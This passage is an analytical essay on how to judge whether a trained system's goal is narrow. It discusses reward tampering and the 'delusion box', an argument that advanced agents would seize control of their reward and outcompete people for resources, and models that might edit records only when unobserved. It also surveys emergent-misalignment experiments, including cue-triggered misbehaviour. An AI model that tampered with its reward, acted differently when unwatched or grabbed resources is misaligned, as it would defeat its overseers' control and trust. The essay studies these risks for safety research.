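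Suppose an agent is trained to play a board game, and a software fault records a lost game as a win, so the agent receives its reward. This is evidence that reward depends on the records and not on the board. A reward without a recorded win would be evidence against that, but it never happens, because the training procedure reads rewards from the records. Accidents can therefore refute the hypothesis that reward depends on the board, but not the hypothesis that it depends on the records. If the operator took rewards from some other source, the same problem would arise for that source.

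The agent doesn't need to be convinced that the records matter in order to act on the possibility. Suppose it wins 90 per cent of its games by playing well, and could also guarantee a win in the records at no cost. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the hypothesis that only the records matter, and suppose that otherwise only the board does. Playing well is worth 0.9 per game under either hypothesis. Playing well and guaranteeing the record is worth

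$$0.9(1-p) + p = 0.9 + 0.1p$$

The second option is better whenever $p$ is above zero. If $p$ is 0.01, though, the advantage is only 0.001 per game, so even a small drawback or risk would outweigh it.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the ambiguity gives the agent an incentive to take control of its own reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes their more drastic conclusion that, given two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Even an agent whose goal concerned a single number could do this if it kept using resources to remove ever smaller risks to its reward, as in Yudkowsky's example.

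A related problem is that an agent playing the board game might make the display announce a win. This would be equivalent to choosing a "delusion box", which an agent can use to increase the reward it observes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) discusses the box, and Ring and Orseau had shown in 2011 that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use it. Taylor et al. (2016) listed eight research problems, one of which is how to avoid such behaviour by building systems that pursue goals about the environment and not about their own sensory data.

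These results concern agents that consider what their goal might be, and a trained network need not do that. As Turner argued, reward may simply have reinforced good moves. Cohen and colleagues therefore give no reason to think that an ordinary game-playing network is uncertain about its goal. But engineers who try to work out the network's goal from the training record alone face the same ambiguity as the idealized agent.

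### Requiring every interpretation to be narrow

If nothing settles which candidate is the network's goal, we could reserve the word "narrow" for cases where the goal is narrow on every admissible interpretation. We can treat vague words such as "bald" the same way, since some claims about who is bald are true wherever we draw the line.

To apply this rule, engineers need a way to decide which interpretations are admissible. Fitting the training games isn't a strict enough test, because Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible set contains goals about almost anything, so no network's goal would count as narrow.

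If only the board, the display and the records are admissible, the records prevent the network's goal from counting as narrow under the rule. The result may be different if the network receives only board positions as input. Dennett's principle of parsimony would then exclude the display and the records, which the network cannot detect, and leave only the board.

A goal that passes this test is more reassuring than one that is narrow only on the most likely interpretation, because the engineers don't need to know which interpretation is right. But they should judge narrowness by what a capable system would do to achieve the goal under each interpretation, rather than by the size of the thing the goal is about. This includes checking whether the system would change the stored position.

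### Comparing the goal with a list of rivals

A weaker claim is that the network's goal is narrow compared with certain alternatives. For example, the engineers might say that it pursues a winning position rather than a win shown on the display or entered in the records.

Researchers can test this claim. While the network is losing a game, they could make the display announce that it has won and let the game continue. If the network can see the display and wants only that announcement, it has no reason to keep looking for good moves, but if it wants a winning position, it should keep looking. To test for a goal about the records, they would need a system that knows about the file and can change it, such as a language model that can run commands.

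If the system keeps playing well and leaves the file alone in these tests, its goal is narrow relative to the list. The engineers can then expect it not to tamper with the display or the records in similar conditions. They have learned nothing about candidates they left out, such as a high score from the network's own evaluation of the position. Anyone can make a goal look narrow by comparing it only with other narrow goals, so the list should include the candidates that would be most dangerous if correct.

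### Letting history or mechanism decide

The engineers could also use a theory of content to choose between the candidates. They would need the training history or a good account of the network's mechanism, as well as a reason to accept the theory.

On Papineau's theory, the records are a natural choice, since the training procedure rewarded the wins recorded there. Martínez's theory seems to favour the board, because the winning position explains why the display and the records both showed a win. If Neander's theory extends to goals, it also favours the board, as long as the network responds to the arrangement of the pieces and has no information about the display or the records.

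The theories therefore disagree about whether the network's goal is the one most exposed to the rest of the world. Engineers may not need to settle this to predict what the network will do. If the network cannot detect the records, changing them will not affect its moves, whatever its goal refers to. This conclusion is useful for safety, but it follows from the network's wiring, not from a theory of reference.

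### Speaking only of reach

A more practical option is to study when the system acts outside its task and what it does then, instead of asking what the goal refers to. The evidence would be its behaviour in varied situations and an account of what its outputs can affect.

A network that can only output legal moves has little reach under any of the three interpretations. It cannot edit the file, so it can best get a win into the records by winning the game. If the operator gives the same task to a language model that can run commands, the model may have much greater reach even if its goal has the same content.

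Engineers can observe reach in the situations they test but have to extrapolate to others. Suppose the language model has access to the records and leaves them alone in 1,000 test games. This fits both "it never edits the records" and "it never edits the records when someone might notice". As with two candidate goals, the engineers could decide between these descriptions only by changing the conditions.

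The old problem has therefore returned only in part. There may be no answer to whether the model's goal is really about the board or the records, but there is an answer to whether it would edit the records unobserved, even if the right test is hard to create. By speaking of reach, the engineers replace a possible indeterminacy with underdetermination, which better evidence can reduce.

They can also depend less on extrapolation by limiting what the system can do. If a secure program accepts only legal moves, they can rely on that program to protect the file.

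### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models show that it is risky to assume a system trained on a narrow task will change only in how it does that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the existing model further on a smaller set of data) using only insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and advocating the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it also occurs with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

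Domingues and colleagues measured the effect in eight models whose weights are publicly available. They fine-tuned each model separately on 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out any test items on the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ is the rate afterwards, they define the shift as

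$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 50 to 60 per cent gives a shift of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, because the behaviour rose by a fifth of the maximum possible increase. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift over all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
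| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no shift, so the bad answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning itself. Some of Ministral's large shift may be due to its loss of ability. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean that the model is robust, because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The researchers trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers. Still, most of the models became noticeably worse on subjects outside their fine-tuning data.

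The effect may be less stable than these figures suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but finds that it depended heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. When the lengths were evened out, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The paper reports only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the effect.

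*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence of an internal cause of misalignment. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of the judged responses were misaligned. When the researchers removed a particular set of directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, no judged responses were misaligned. Adding those directions to the original model produced broad misalignment without fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the directions matter in the models tested, but the results in *An Emergent Mirage* are a reason not to assume that every case works the same way.

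*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* examines methods for preventing broad misalignment while still letting a model learn the narrow behaviour. In their review of earlier work, Domingues and colleagues say that such methods reduce broad misalignment but do not eliminate it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three other remedies: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and adding training prompts that give an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. These reduced or eliminated misalignment on existing tests, but each could leave a model that misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved well but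 became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. Ordinary tests would have missed this behaviour, and tests using only recipes would have made it look much narrower than it was.

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior on many subjects, but it doesn't show what any model's goal is about. If a model gives harmful answers on many subjects, its goal might be for people to come to harm, or it might be to write what a malicious character would write. The model might also have no goal and just be more likely to produce text of a certain kind. A goal of writing like a malicious character is fairly narrow, since it is about text, but it could affect the model's answers on any subject.

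The details of the misbehaviour make it less likely that fine-tuning always gives models the same wish to cause harm. If it did, we might expect models with the same overall rate of misalignment to misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on eight standard questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the shifts differed by more than 0.20 for at least one behaviour. This still leaves several possible goals for each model. The directions that the persona researchers removed might represent a malicious character, contempt for the user or a style of writing, and removing them would not show which.

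Researchers could try to distinguish a goal of causing harm from a goal of sounding like a villain by giving a model a choice between an action that would quietly cause harm and a harmless reply that sounds malicious. A model with the first goal should choose the action, and a model with the second should choose the reply.
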